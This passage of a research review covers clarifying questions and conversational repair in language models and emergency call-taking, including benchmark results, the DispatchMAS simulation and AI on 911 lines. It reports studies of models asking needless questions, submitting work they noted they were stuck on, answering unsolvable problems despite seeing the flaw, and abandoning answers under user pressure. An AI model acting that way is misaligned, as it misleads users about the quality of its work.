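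Newer models also sometimes ask too much. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in their agents' questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash in 8%. Gemini 3 Flash more often left out something it needed to ask, in 31% of such attempts. The most common fault overall was putting several questions into one, which would be especially awkward on the phone.

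*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes unnecessary questions that models ask when people request data and charts. A model may split one point into ever finer distinctions, ask again about something the user has already specified, or ask whether the user really wants that type of chart. It may also work out the right meaning and still ask, "is this what you mean?" Such confirmation is wasteful for a chart but can be worthwhile for an address, as with the customers who read phone numbers back to directory enquiries.

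A question can also be too vague to help. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives the example "Can you provide more details?" This resembles an open request such as "sorry?", except that an agent with the user's whole message could usually name what is missing. The test's simulated users don't answer such questions with specific details, but a real person might guess what the agent needed, so the test may understate how useful vague questions are.

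Questions can be too specific as well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that the user would not know. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and then asked mainly about how the software should behave. It asked four questions on average and gathered nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

Because both kinds of failure matter, Trinh and colleagues score agents on the share of gaps they ask about (*R*) and the share of their questions that are on target (*P*):

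Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them useful, would have *R* = 80% and *P* = 8%. Its score would be 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would give 44%. The formula treats all unnecessary questions as equally harmful, which is a simplification, because asking a caller to repeat her name does less harm before the ambulance has left than during CPR.

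Asking more often does not guarantee a better result. In 100 sessions of office work for *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% and succeeded in 3%. Claude asked less often and more vaguely, but succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.2's questions did harm. How often a model asks also depends heavily on the test, since GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of the office tasks set by Pu and colleagues.

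Clarifying questions, even useful ones, may make users less likely to report errors in the answers that follow. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (2026) examined how users reacted to answers containing an error. People reported the error in 30% of cases if the model had asked clarifying questions beforehand and 38% if it had not. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, being asked may make people assume that the model has understood them, much as a call-taker who has confirmed an address may be less likely to check it again. People who were asked questions also sent fewer follow-up requests, perhaps because the answers suited them better.

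### Answering without asking

A model can deal with ambiguity without asking a question by answering every likely reading, such as by naming the actress in each version of *Annie*. Su and Cardie would count that as an answer without a clarifying question, just like a reply that named one actress and ignored the others. Their figures therefore show how rarely models asked, but not how often they guessed without saying so. The long replies that Shaikh and colleagues found in real chats may sometimes also deal with ambiguity without a question. The researchers classify these replies as a way of reducing misunderstanding, though possibly an inefficient one.

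Covering every reading of a request works well in writing because a reader can skip to the part that applies, but a caller has to listen to everything in order. Asking "Which town?" is much quicker than giving separate instructions for Norton and Weston, and a frightened caller might follow the wrong ones. Covering every reading is also harder for an agent that acts. It can describe two places in one reply, but sending an ambulance to both would leave one fewer for somebody else.

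Stating an assumption takes less time than asking a question. A voice agent could say, "I'm sending them to Mill Lane in Norton," and leave the caller to object. The caller then has to notice any mistake, as when Swedish operators show their understanding in passing, and this is harder while performing CPR or listening in a second language.

*ClarEval* treats "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the agent has invented a condition instead of asking about it. Stating an assumption is still better than making it silently, provided that the user sees it before the agent acts on it. If the assumption appears only in a final report, the user learns of any mistake after the work is done.

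Pu and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can ask fewer questions and make assumptions instead while keeping much of the benefit of asking. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions and it should not guess, or that the user was very busy and it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Extra information raised its average score with the waiting user, and it kept about two-thirds of that improvement with the busy user. The loss may be acceptable when the user can check and redo the task, but it would not be in an emergency call if the missing information included the address.

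### Noticing a gap and acting on it

In the busy-user experiment, the same details were missing whatever the agent believed about the user, so the instructions seem to have changed its willingness to ask more than its ability to notice what was missing. Su and Cardie found a similar pattern in models such as GPT-4.1, which could often identify an ambiguous question but hardly ever asked about one. They suspect that training rewards direct answers.

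Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to keep to what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning during the task that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often failed to notice that anything was missing. They continued confidently with a wrong belief about the task, so being able to ask a person made little difference.

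An agent that asks may also misunderstand the answer, just as a call-taker may ask for the house number and write down the wrong one. Li and colleagues tested their agents on requirements that had been missing at first but that the simulated clients had since fully explained. The agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong, depending on the model.

These failures need different remedies. An instruction to ask more can help a model that detects missing information but doesn't ask about it, as it helped Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 could not tell the complete reports from the shortened ones, and when given the same instruction, it asked about nearly all of them.

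## Can language models repair a misunderstanding once it has surfaced?

A model that guesses instead of asking may still be able to correct its mistake, because the user can object to what it says. Suppose a voice agent answers the invented Mill Lane call and says, "I'm sending an ambulance to fifty Mill Lane." The man replies, "No, fifteen." The agent first has to recognise that he is correcting the house number and not, say, adding a flat number. Then it has to change the house number in the dispatch order, because if it only apologises, the ambulance will still go to number fifty.

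Most studies cover only one of these steps. Research on recognising trouble mainly uses recordings of people talking to each other, while research on responding to it mainly uses typed exchanges with a model.

### Recognising that the user has signalled trouble

Older voice assistants often failed to recognise that a user had not understood them. Galbraith and Gómez i Martínez (2023), in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants*, gave Google Assistant and Apple's Siri requests, such as setting a reminder or making a call, that needed a further detail. When the assistant asked for the detail, the user said "huh?" A person would have repeated the question. In English, Google Assistant treated "huh" as the answer to eight of its ten questions. It set a reminder titled "huh", added "huh" to a shopping list and searched the user's contacts for similar names. It repeated its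 question only when setting a timer, which it eventually cancelled.

In English, Siri usually sent the user to Apple's website. In Spanish, it often said that it had not understood and asked the user to repeat themselves, as if the user's "¿eh?" were the trouble source. The test was small and both products have changed since, but it shows how an agent waiting for a name or a time can mistake a repair for the missing detail.

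People start repairs with "Huh?", which should be one of the easier signals to recognise, but also with phrases that would be ordinary statements anywhere else. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained software to detect repair initiations in recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers. One person described an odd geometric object and the other had to find it on a screen. Most of the repairs were candidate understandings, as when one speaker offered "horizontally" and the other confirmed, "yes, horizontally".

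The software used the transcript and sound of each stretch of talk, along with features that conversation analysts associate with repair, such as repeated words, question forms, pitch, loudness and pauses. The researchers measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which, like Ask-F1, balances misses against false alarms. The score was 79% with a language model's representation of the text, 82% with a representation of the sound added, and 95% with the conversation-analytic features as well.

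An agent could not expect to reach 95% in a live conversation, because the software could also read the turns after the repair, including the other speaker's answer. An agent that has just heard "horizontally?" has to supply that answer itself. Without the later turns, the score fell to between 82% and 84%. Even the text contained information about the sound, because people had transcribed the recordings by hand and added question marks where they heard a questioning tone.

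Ngo and colleagues balanced their data so that repairs were about as common as other talk, which makes repairs easier to detect than in real conversation. They also report a total of 712 samples, but their categories add up to 599. The repairs that even the best version missed included "sorry again?"

A follow-up study, *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), added video and kept repairs as rare as they are in natural conversation. It used eight hours of the Dutch recordings, which contained 378 repairs, and seven hours of French conversations over a screen, which contained only 47.

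| What the software used | F1, French | F1, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Text and sound | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Video features only | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| Text, sound and video | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model without special training | 35.4% | 54.1% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Each is an average of the F1 for repairs and the F1 for ordinary talk, so software that never detected a repair would still score nearly 50%. Qwen2.5-Omni scored barely above that level in Dutch and below it in French. It is a small model by current standards, and larger ones may do better.

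Video helped because people frown, shake their heads or lean forward when they have trouble understanding. An agent on a phone line has only text and sound, so the first row of the table is a better guide to what it could do. The transcript was the most important input in both languages. Removing the language model that processed it lowered the score by 37 points in French and 20 in Dutch. Speech recognition errors are therefore more serious, because software that drops or mishears a short "what?" could remove the main sign that the caller is having trouble understanding.

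### Keeping or changing an answer

An agent that recognises a challenge still has to decide whether to give way. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this choice with 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and the question is how many crayons she has.

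Five models answered every problem. The researchers then challenged each answer in three ways, starting again from the model's first answer each time:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that 96 is correct?", using whatever answer the model had given.
- "Shouldn't it be 36?", using the same number every time. They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the solvable problems.

The first challenge resembles an open request, the second points to the answer, and the third offers an alternative. For an unsolvable problem, the researchers counted a response as correct if the model said it could not answer. The ranges in the table cover all three challenges.

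| Model | Solvable problems right at first | Unsolvable problems right at first | Right answers kept, solvable | Wrong answers corrected, unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | about 20–30% |

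All the models did much worse on the unsolvable problems, and none responded correctly to even half of them. They often mentioned the difficulty and answered anyway. GPT-4o wrote that the negative numbers in Faye's problem suggested a mistake, treated −6 as 6 and answered 96. Claude multiplied the numbers as they stood and answered −96 without comment. Among the wrong answers to unsolvable problems, between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude) mentioned the difficulty. These shares are approximate, because the researchers counted the mentions with simple software that was about 75% accurate.

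GPT-4o was the least likely of the well-known models to change its answer when challenged. It kept nearly all its right answers, but it also repeated 72% to 77% of its wrong ones. The form of the challenge made little difference.

DeepSeek had the opposite problem. After a plain "Are you sure?", it kept only 57% of its right answers to solvable problems. It corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but there were few of those to correct. Its overall accuracy on the solvable problems would therefore have fallen from 95% to about 57%:

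(0.95 × 0.57) + (0.05 × 0.66) ≈ 0.57

On the unsolvable problems, the same tendency to change its answer raised its accuracy from 18% to more than half, because most of its first answers were wrong. So a model's willingness to reconsider is useful only if it is more willing when it is wrong. DeepSeek changed about two-thirds of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but also more than 40% of its right ones. (An appendix to the paper puts its later accuracy on solvable problems at 37%, which doesn't fit the more detailed figures used here.)

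Claude came closest to making this distinction on the solvable problems. It kept 98% of its right answers and corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong ones, although it had only about 50 wrong answers to correct. It did badly when the researchers suggested 36 for an unsolvable problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues measured how far the suggestion influenced each model by comparing the number of times it answered 36 after each challenge:

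influence = log₁₀ (times it answered 36 after the suggestion / average times after the other two challenges)

On the unsolvable problems, GPT-4o's score was close to 0, so the suggestion made almost no difference. Claude's score was 2.31, which means it answered 36 about 200 times as often when the user suggested it. With the suggestion, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems, including, judging from the other figures, about half of those it had correctly declined to answer at first.

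Claude's behaviour may be more reasonable than it looks. If a problem leaves out how many apples someone bought, no calculation can rule out 36, and a user who suggests that number might know something the problem doesn't mention. But it would be more careful to reply that 36 is possible only if the missing number has a particular value. Mistral's behaviour is harder to justify, because it also answered 36 about 35 times as often on problems with a single right answer.

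Newer versions of these models may respond differently. Lachenmaier and colleagues argue that the differences between the models matter in themselves, because users can't learn one way of challenging an answer that works with every model. Someone used to GPT-4o might push hard against a mistake, and the same pressure could make another model abandon a correct answer.

### How maths problems differ from misunderstandings

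The maths test has a clear advantage over ordinary conversation because the researchers know which answers are right. They expect similar patterns elsewhere but have not yet tested this, and there are good reasons to expect some differences.

The most important difference is who knows the right answer. A caller who says "No, fifteen" is the authority on what he meant, so the agent should normally accept the correction at once, whereas a user who suggests 36 has no such authority over the answer to a sum. GPT-4o's resistance to correction on arithmetic therefore doesn't show that it would insist on the wrong house number. Claude's readiness to accept 36 would be a fault in a maths tutor, but the same readiness to accept a caller's correction would suit a call-taker.

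Call-takers need to accept some of a caller's objections and resist others. A caller knows which house he is in, but he may be wrong that his father is breathing normally. An agent that gives way whenever the caller objects would record the right address but could then fail to start CPR instructions.

The challenges also differ from third-position repairs, which usually supply the right meaning, as when the press officer said she meant the roads. "Are you sure?" adds no information and only prompts the model to check its own work. A model that can't find its mistake has little reason to change its answer.

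The researchers told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to produce a number even when none made sense. Also, the fault was in the problems themselves, not in how anyone heard or read them, so the first reply is more a test of whether the model asks for clarification than of whether it can recover from a misunderstanding.

### Using the user's correction

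There is less evidence about what models do when a user explains the mistake. According to Lachenmaier and colleagues, Balaraman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT models often failed to use a correction in their next response. Pütz and Esposito argued in 2024 that models, unlike people, do not consider other meanings of what the user originally said. Both studies concern older models.

More recent results are encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to 500 difficult requests and made four faulty versions of each. The faulty versions swapped a cause with its effect, reversed a condition, named the wrong thing or left out a crucial detail. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts could become one to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and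 without feedback from a simulated user. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 examples of feedback from real chats.

| Model | Planted errors fixed without feedback | With feedback | Problems in real chats fixed without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

Gemini found most of the planted errors without help, because someone who understands the subject can see they are wrong. But rereading would not reveal a misheard house number, so the agent depends entirely on what the caller says to catch that mistake.

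The study doesn't show how well models use that kind of correction, because the researchers removed feedback that applied to only one user. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This filter removed about half of the feedback from real chats. It was reasonable, since they wanted feedback that could improve answers for everybody. But "it should be vegan" resembles "I meant fifteen" much more than a report of a programming error does.

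Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each problem had gone away. Its judgments agreed well with people's on the planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the real chats, the kappa was only 0.24, so those results are much less certain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the same judge compare pairs of answers without seeing the feedback. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge preferred it just 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 81% of the time for Qwen's. A developer who used such a judge to choose training examples could reward answers that ignored the user's correction. This risk would be greater for misunderstandings about what the user meant, which are even harder for a judge to spot.

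Neither this study nor the maths test used speech, so neither shows whether an agent would notice that it had also misheard the correction. If the agent says "fifty" and hears "No, fifty", asking for the digits separately would be a sensible reply.

### Whether the user says anything

These repairs depend on the user noticing the mistake and pointing it out. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that AI systems remove opportunities to correct mistakes when they pass messages between people. In one imagined case, a head of state asks an assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant assumes the more serious meaning. The ministry's own assistant then reads the letter as an order, and the minister sees only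 a confident summary. The head of state never sees how others interpreted the request, so third-position repair is impossible. The paper offers no new measurements of how often this happens.

People who do see a problem are less likely to raise it with a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had 108 adults each talk aloud for ten minutes with Cleverbot, a chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen, while others heard them from a woman sitting opposite, who repeated what a researcher read to her through a hidden earpiece. The researchers told some people in each group that the replies came from a chatbot and did not tell the others.

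Reading the replies on a screen reduced the odds that someone would start a repair by 32%, and knowing that the words came from a chatbot reduced them by 41%. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 3% to 52% and 14% to 59%, respectively.

Some of the difference that Corti and Gillespie found between the screen and the human speaker may have arisen because people who saw the replies on a screen suspected they were talking to a machine. *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) describes a related experiment in which most people who read a chatbot's replies guessed that it was a machine, even though nobody had told them. When a person spoke the replies, 17 of 20 people suspected nothing.

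People had some reason not to signal problems to Cleverbot, since it repaired only about 22% of the ones they did signal, on average. Today's models reply far more sensibly, and people who use them every day may now expect more. But if callers still hold back with a machine, agents will have trouble stating an assumption and relying on the user to object. A caller who would correct a human call-taker might not correct the agent's "fifty".

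People also leave many repairs unfinished in written conversations. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, studied 3,750 posts and their comments in 25 Reddit communities. They coded a sample by hand and trained software on it to find repair initiations in the rest. At least one appeared in 58% of the discussions, and 45% of the initiations received no reply.

In the hand-coded sample, only 66 of about 355 initiations (19%) went uncompleted. The person who had caused the trouble completed 187, and somebody else completed the other 102. Goddard and Gillespie regard 45% as a cautious estimate, because a repair can also fail after someone replies. But the software may have counted some ordinary questions as repairs, and the definition was already broad enough to include "But why can't you?" in reply to someone who said they couldn't post a video.

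Only eight of the hand-coded initiations were open requests such as "huh?", perhaps because readers can reread a comment and say exactly what confused them. Someone typing to an agent can do the same, so the agent should be able to locate the problem more easily than it could on the phone.

A chatbot will nearly always reply, so it would beat Reddit on the share of repairs that get an answer, but that is weak evidence that the answers fix the problem. The Reddit results are more useful as a warning to developers that a user who stops replying may not have got what they wanted, because people often leave written conversations with a misunderstanding unresolved, even when they are talking to other people.

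## How have language models done in the call-taker's role?

Physicians have rated a language model highly as an emergency dispatcher, but only in simulated calls where the same model also played the caller. On real phone lines, AI systems mostly answer non-emergency calls. The centres that use them have published figures on how many calls their staff no longer have to handle, but almost nothing on how often the systems misunderstand callers.

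### One model questioning another

In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 emergency calls in which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o played both the dispatcher and the caller. They based the scenarios on 50 anonymised hospital records and gave each patient two different callers, such as a relative and a bystander. The caller had to talk like a layperson and could use only what the scenario described.

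Before each turn, the dispatcher updates a summary of the call, chooses one of 32 kinds of emergency, and retrieves the rules and instructions for that kind. Then it asks one question or gives one instruction in plain language. If the caller hasn't said enough to identify the kind of emergency, it chooses "Lack of Information" instead of guessing.

A caller might say, "It's my dad, he's gone a funny colour." That could mean choking, a heart problem or something else, so the dispatcher might ask, "Is he awake?" If the caller says no, the system may have enough information to retrieve the instructions for an unconscious patient.

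The fallback can stop the system from choosing too early, but it doesn't always do so. Li and colleagues reviewed some of the failed calls and found that the dispatcher sometimes settled on the wrong kind of emergency too soon, and sometimes overloaded the caller with questions. The fallback also doesn't protect against mishearing. If "he's not breathing" reached the model as "he's not bleeding", the model might treat its information as complete.

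### What the physicians thought

Four physicians with emergency training rated the transcripts and judged that the dispatcher had contacted the right other services in 94% of cases and given advice in 91%. Some of their other questions drew on conversation analysis and bear more directly on repair.

| What the physicians judged | Calls rated well |
|---|---|
| Both sides reached a clear, medically useful account of the main problem | 70 of 80 |
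| The dispatcher explained why it needed to ask its questions | 70 of 80 |
| The dispatcher established how the caller knew about the problem | 72 of 80 |
| The dispatcher handled resistance without making it worse | 77 of 80 |
| The dispatcher acknowledged the caller's role, such as victim or bystander | 77 of 80 |

A good rating meant 4 or 5 out of 5, except on the third question, which took a yes or no.

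The physicians' screen showed only the conversation and the rating form, so the first result is indirect evidence of mutual understanding. The physicians could see whether the two sides seemed to agree, but could not easily check whether the agreed account matched the patient's case. In the calls that Garcia studied, people seemed to agree while understanding different things.

The study had no human call-takers for comparison, so we can't tell from the 70 out of 80 whether the model did better or worse than a person would have. The raters were physicians, who may notice different faults than call-takers would. They were less impressed by how many questions the dispatcher asked, which they rated 3 out of 5 in 37% of cases.

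### Bundled questions and difficult callers

Li and colleagues then varied how the dispatcher asked its questions but kept the medical cases the same. Asking one question at a time got the most consistently good ratings. Asking several at once made the two sides work together less well and the call seem less efficient. If a dispatcher asks, "Is he awake, is he breathing, and has he taken anything?", a caller who answers "yes" leaves at least two of the questions open.

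In another test, the researchers changed the caller's behaviour. Some callers resisted questions or instructions, some were bystanders who knew little, and others began with a vague, everyday description. The dispatcher still completed most of the basic steps, but the quality of the conversations fell, especially when callers resisted.

These simulated callers resisted because the researchers had told them to. In the case Svennevig analysed, the operators' questions made the caller angry. The simulation can show how a dispatcher copes with an uncooperative caller, but it is less useful for finding out whether the dispatcher's questions would make a caller uncooperative.

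The researchers also compared 40 calls from fluent speakers with 40 from callers with limited English. They told the second group to use short phrases and simple words, make grammatical mistakes, misunderstand occasionally and struggle with long or multi-part questions. None of the ratings differed significantly between the two groups, although the largest differences were in how well the dispatcher gave guidance.

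With so few calls, the test could easily have missed a real problem. If the dispatcher had done something correctly in 36 of the fluent calls and only 30 of the others, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The dispatcher also asked short questions, one at a time, which may have spared the less fluent callers much of the difficulty. That would fit the Los Angeles results, in which a simpler protocol helped callers with limited English.

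### What the simulated calls left out

The conversations were text, so the dispatcher received every word as the caller produced it. A caller with limited English made grammar mistakes but had no accent, and there was no speech recognition software to transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". The text also carried no background sounds, such as gasping.

Every caller gave the same address, 123 Main Street, so the dispatcher never had to work out which church square someone meant or deal with a street that its computer placed in another area. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this removed many of the problems that delay real calls, and recommend varying the addresses in future.

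Using the same model on both sides probably also made misunderstandings rarer. Both copies of GPT-4o learned from the same text what people usually mean by a phrase like "gone a funny colour", but a real caller may mean something else by it. The researchers also designed the callers mainly to sound distressed, so the dispatcher had little practice with calm callers like the man in the South African axe case.

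The dispatcher appeared to respond faster in life-threatening cases, taking 1.8 seconds per turn compared with 2.1 to 2.4 seconds in others. But the researchers estimated these times from the transcripts, so the figures don't show how long a caller would have waited. Li and colleagues also warn that a shorter call is not necessarily better, because repair can make a call longer and safer.

They present the system as a way to test protocols and a possible basis for tools that assist call-takers, not as a replacement for call-takers. It is well suited to testing protocols because researchers can try a confusing question without putting a patient at risk.

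### AI on real phone lines

Emergency centres in the United States have begun to use AI on their phone lines, partly because they are short of staff. In May 2024, the NCJA, a criminal justice association, reported that fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI in their 911 centres. By October 2026, one system in Lake County, Indiana, had handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The Salt Lake Valley's centre scheduled the launch of its own AI agent for December 4, as KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports.

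These systems generally leave 911 calls to people, with a narrow exception in New Orleans. Tyler (2026) explains in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the system there answers a 911 call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. If the caller says yes, the system tells them that the centre knows about the crash and that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more information.

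The question is a candidate understanding. The design makes most errors fairly harmless: if the software fails to recognise a "yes", the caller waits for a person. A mistaken "yes" is more dangerous. Someone nearby whose father has collapsed might not catch the question, say "yes, yes, please hurry", and then hear that emergency services already know about the accident. The city's emergency centre calls the system a success, but Tyler's report gives no count of such mistakes.

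Arlington County, Virginia, uses a similar check on its non-emergency line. The system asks why the person is calling, matches the answer to a topic such as storm damage, and asks the caller to confirm the topic. If the caller says no, the system transfers the call to a call-taker. Kane reports in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that the centre received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022.

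The AI may not have caused all of that reduction. The county also hired a company to take reports of vehicles towed from private property. The centre had handled 19,318 tow and repossession reports in 2022, and moving most of them elsewhere could account for more than a third of the reduction.

Other systems rely on the caller or the software to recognise that a person should take over. In Salem, Oregon, an assistant called Ava transfers callers who say "dispatcher" three times, though a caller with limited English may not know the word. It also transfers a call if it detects a gunshot. In *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026), assistant fire chief Brian Carrara said that Ava was handling 60.7% of calls after about a month, above the target of 40%. He also said that it speaks 45 languages and can detect anxiety, but gave no accuracy figures for either.

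*Auto311* (2023) describes an earlier system that makes more use of its own uncertainty. After each reply, the system checks whether a person should take the call. If not, it fills in a report and uses confidence scores to guide its follow-up questions, so a low score for an entry can prompt it to ask again.

### What a diverted call means

Reported figures from San Diego County differ widely by source. The sheriff's office said the system had diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers in its first week (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, Motorola Solutions' account of its own product, gives a much higher rate but does not explain how the company calculated it.

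The rate may have risen as the office automated more kinds of calls, or the two figures may count different things. Motorola also advertises a five-week deployment, but Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* reports that the launch followed a year of onboarding and testing. The news reports name another company, Hyper, as the supplier.

The office also reported an average hold time of 128 seconds for callers waiting for a dispatcher on one Tuesday, down from 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. The shorter wait is useful for callers, but two days are too few to separate the software's effect from differences in staffing or call volume.

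None of these figures measures how well the system understood callers. If a caller gives up after the system misunderstands them twice, the centre may count the call as diverted. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to listen to a sample of recordings, including calls where the caller hung up, and check what each caller wanted.

### Accents and translation

There seem to be no published accent-specific results for any of these phone systems. Tyler raises the risk that the New Orleans system could misunderstand people with strong accents, but reports no test of it. Fairfax County in Virginia tested a system in English and Spanish in August 2025, but its announcement doesn't report how accurately the system understood either language. Error rates for accents vary so much between speech recognition systems that a centre can't safely assume its own system will do well with them.

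San Diego's staff prepared their system for local speech by teaching it neighbourhood names and abbreviations such as "IB" for Imperial Beach. That should help with place names, but it doesn't show how well the system handles different pronunciations.

*TRIDENT* (2025), a proposed design for emergency calls in the Caribbean, warns that speakers under acute stress tend to shift towards a more creole form of speech, which speech recognition transcribes least accurately. If so, tests on calm speakers would underestimate how many errors speech recognition makes in real emergency calls.

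Some centres use AI to translate rather than to answer callers. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited a 911 centre in Ohio that uses it to translate text messages in 55 languages. The supplier had given staff no data on the translations' accuracy, and nobody was checking whether the tool made responses faster, as intended.

Two of the visitors, from a local support service, had trouble when they tried the system in their own languages. It supported only Modern Standard Arabic, which Arabic speakers rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

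The trial was informal, so it can't provide an error rate. But it revealed a problem with correcting misunderstandings that more accurate translation would only partly solve. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original, while the person texting never sees the translation and isn't told that the system is using one. Because neither can compare the two versions, a mistranslation may surface only if the dispatcher's reply makes no sense.

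### Helping human call-takers

AI can also assess calls that people have already handled. *LogiDebrief* (2025) describes a system that Nashville's emergency centre used to help check whether call-takers had followed the required procedures in 1,701 real calls. The researchers estimate that it saved about 312 hours, or 11 minutes per call. Such a system could help a centre find questions that call-takers missed, but reviewing calls does not show how a model would have handled them.

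The best evidence on live emergency calls comes from an older kind of software. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. The software transcribed each call and estimated every second how likely the patient was to be in cardiac arrest. When it identified a suspected arrest, the researchers randomised whether the call-taker saw an alert.

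Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, call-takers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest in both groups.

Yet the software itself found more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did when Blomberg and colleagues compared the two across all 169,049 calls it had processed.

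| | Call-takers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not cardiac arrest | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Fewer than 1% of the calls involved a cardiac arrest, so even a low rate of false alarms produced far more false alerts than true ones. If call-takers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. The extra ambulances might be justified, depending on whether other patients had to wait longer.

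The call-takers often did not act on the alerts. Blomberg and colleagues think in hindsight that they should have trained the call-takers more, and say that the software needs to raise fewer false alarms. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A call-taker who had just heard that the patient was breathing could not tell whether the software had detected something important or made a mistake. The software might have helped the call-taker find out by suggesting a question, such as "Is his chest moving up and down?", but the trial tested only the alert.

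## When is a clarifying question worth the delay?

A clarifying question delays action, but acting on a wrong guess can do much more harm. An agent should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the downside of asking. The expected benefit is the average benefit across the possible situations, weighted by how likely each one is.

Decision theory has a measure of the most an answer could be worth, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). For an agent that wants to keep its costs low, the formula is:

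EVPI = minₐ Σₛ p(s) C(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ C(a, s)

Here *s* is a possible situation, such as the caller being at number 15, *p(s)* is its probability, and *C(a, s)* is the cost of taking action *a* in that situation. The part before the minus sign is the lowest average cost the agent can get by choosing an action now. The part after it is the average cost if the agent learns the true situation before choosing. The difference is how much learning the situation first would lower the average cost.

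In the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), "perfect" means that the answer is always true and the agent always understands it. Real answers are worth less, so a question is never worth asking if the harm from asking it exceeds the EVPI.

### Two emergency decisions

Suppose an agent answers the invented Mill Lane call and assigns a probability of 0.8 to number 15 and 0.2 to number 50. Sending the ambulance to the wrong house wastes 480 seconds, and asking a question takes 5.

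| Action | Cost if he is at 15 | Cost if he is at 50 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to 15 | 0 | 480 | 96 seconds |
| Send to 50 | 480 | 0 | 384 seconds |
| Ask first | 5 | 5 | 5 seconds |

Without asking, the agent's best choice is number 15, with an expected delay of 96 seconds. A perfect answer would save all 96 seconds, so a question that takes 5 is well worth asking. Asking saves time on average as long as the chance of error is above 5/480, or about 1%, so an agent that is 98% sure of the address should still check it.

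Now suppose the probability that the father needs CPR is 0.6. Giving CPR to someone who doesn't need it causes 1 unit of harm, and withholding it from someone who does causes 50. The delay from asking a question adds 1 unit of harm if he needs CPR and none if he doesn't.

| Action | Cost if he needs CPR | Cost if he does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
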